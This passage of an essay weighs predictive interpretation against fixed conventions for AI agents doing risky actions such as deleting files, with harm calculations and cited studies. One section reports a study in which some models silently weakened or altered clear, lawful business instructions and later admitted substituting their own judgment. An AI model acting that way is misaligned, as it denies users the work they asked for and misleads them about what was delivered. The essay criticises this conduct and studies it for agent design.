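So far every error has counted equally, but leaving unwanted drafts in an archive is a much smaller mistake than destroying receipts before an audit. Suppose each wrong deletion has weight *D* and each unwanted file left in place has weight 1. Suppose also that a quarter of the predictive agent's errors are wrong deletions and the rest leave unwanted files in place, as all the convention's errors do. For someone who never learns the rule, the average weighted error per use is then 0.15 + 0.05*D* under prediction and 0.45 under the convention.

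The convention causes less harm on average whenever *D* is more than 6. If a wrong deletion is twenty times as bad as leaving clutter, prediction causes an average of 1.15 units of harm per use, more than twice as much as the convention. A one-time user is then better off with the convention, even though it is more than twice as likely to lead to a misreading of her instruction. The rule of lenity has a similar justification, because it also favors the less serious mistake.

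For the recruiter, keeping the files was the more harmful mistake. A developer who chooses the default whose errors do less harm must therefore estimate which mistake is usually worse. This estimate is also a prediction, but it is about users in general, and the developer can make it in advance and correct it if the evidence changes.

### Whether better models make conventions unnecessary

People like giving instructions in ordinary language because they don't have to memorize commands. A fixed convention brings back some of that burden. If a model already interprets instructions as users intend nearly all the time, users seem to have little reason to learn a fixed meaning for "clean up".

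The evidence partly supports this objection. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, OpenAI's o3-mini, a model trained to reason before answering, guessed 44.7% of the unstated requirements, about a fifth more than Llama 3.3. An agent with access to someone's calendar and email might also find out about the audit. It might even work out whether a particular user knows a convention, which the robots in the grid experiment could not do.

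The table shows how the break-even point in the earlier example changes as prediction improves. The last column applies if a person learns the convention after one use.

| Share of instructions that prediction gets wrong | Convention ahead from (learning takes ten uses) | Convention ahead from (learning takes one use) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 27th use | 3rd use |
| 10% | 81st use | 9th use |
| 6% | 401st use | 41st use |
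| 5% | never | never |

When prediction gets only 6% of instructions wrong, almost nobody will benefit enough from a convention within ten uses to justify learning it. But the abilities that make a model better at prediction can also make conventions easier to learn. For example, after tidying a folder, an agent can report that it archived forty files and will delete them if the user says so. The user then learns the rule after one use, without reading a manual.

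A more capable model also won't necessarily do what the writer asked. In *I Know Better Than You*, AlShikh (2026) gave 15 models 145 clear and lawful business instructions, such as drafting payment terms that the parties had already negotiated. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 silently weakened or altered 42.8% and 29.7% of them, respectively. The other thirteen averaged 5.8%, with a high of 13.8%.

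Some of those changes may have been improvements, since a lawyer would also hesitate to draft a clause that might hurt her client. But a user who doesn't know about a change can't reject it, and under Anthropic's constitution a model should not pass off a weakened result as full help. AlShikh challenged the Claude models about 65 of the changes, and 75.4% of the time the model admitted to substituting its own judgment. These admissions are weak evidence of why the models made the changes, because chatbots often agree with users who accuse them of something.

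The instructions in that study were clear, so a better guess about unclear words would not have helped. The results still matter for predictive defaults, because a model trained to look past people's words to what they want may also do so when the words are clear. A convention that explicit instructions prevail makes such departures easier to detect, because a tester can compare the result with the text.

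### Predicting most things and fixing a few

A developer can use both approaches. An agent could predict what people want in ordinary matters, such as the tone of a letter or the order of a list, where a wrong guess wastes a minute. Where a mistake could be serious or irreversible, as in deleting files, sending money or writing to strangers, it could follow a short list of fixed conventions.

OpenAI has moved some way toward this design. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the Spec's rules are defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection. KIberblick describes an example from the Spec in which an agent pays bills automatically but checks with the user first if a payee's bank details have changed. The agent can assume that the user wants the usual bills paid, but new bank details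 may be a sign of fraud.

The list of protected acts needs clear boundaries. Moving a file can also do damage if a program expects it in its old place. Different models may interpret a word like "delete" differently, just as the AI judges disagreed while applying the same canon. A convention would be easier to apply and test if it covered any action after which the user cannot restore the file. Developers can also reduce the problem by having agents put deleted files in a folder that keeps them for thirty days, which would have saved the accountant's receipts under either default.

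Agents, unlike courts, can ask the writer. Congress took about sixteen months to respond to each of the disability rulings, but the office worker can answer a question about her drafts in five seconds.

Interrupting the user does some harm too, so an agent should not ask about everything. If *p* is the chance that a deletion is wrong, *D* is the harm a wrong deletion would do and *q* is the harm of interrupting the user, asking is worthwhile when *pD* is greater than *q*. With *D* at 20 and *q* at 0.5, the agent should ask whenever the chance of a mistake is above 2.5%.

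This calculation is only as accurate as the agent's estimate of *p*, and models have often been poor at noticing that an instruction is unclear. Yang and colleagues cite several 2025 studies that found this. In one of them, *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) gave models a task one piece at a time. The models often guessed at the missing parts early and then relied too heavily on those guesses. In *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering*, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2025) found that coding agents struggled to tell complete instructions from incomplete ones, but did much better on incomplete ones when they asked questions.

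Telling a model to ask when it is unsure therefore doesn't help when it is confident and wrong. An agent would have deleted the accountant's receipts without asking, because nothing in the folder gave it a reason to doubt. A rule that it always ask before permanently deleting files would have caught the mistake. Developers have to keep such rules few, because people who see the same question twenty times a day will start approving it without reading. An agent working overnight may have nobody to ask, so it needs a convention for acting without an answer, such as archiving the files and listing the ones it would have deleted.

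Publishing the conventions mainly helps people who can study them. Developers can read a specification and test their prompts against it, and frequent users can learn the few rules that affect their work. One-time users will do neither, so a convention has to be safe for people who don't know it, or the agent has to explain it when it matters. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*, note that developers around the world have begun to publish such specifications but have little independent guidance on writing them.

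Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in OpenAI's Spec have obvious answers and so don't teach a model or a reader what to do in difficult cases. This is a serious fault in a document that people are supposed to rely on. An example about deleting seven old drafts would be more useful than one about deleting a company's only copy of its accounts, which an agent obviously shouldn't do.

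Published conventions also change. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, describe OpenAI's Spec as evolving with feedback and new cases. That is sensible while developers are still discovering what agents do, but users may have to learn a new rule soon after learning the old one. OpenAI dates each version and publishes a list of changes, which gives developers more warning than the Supreme Court usually gives Congress. A developer could go further and let each business keep its original conventions on deletion and payment until the business chooses to switch, even if the underlying model changes.
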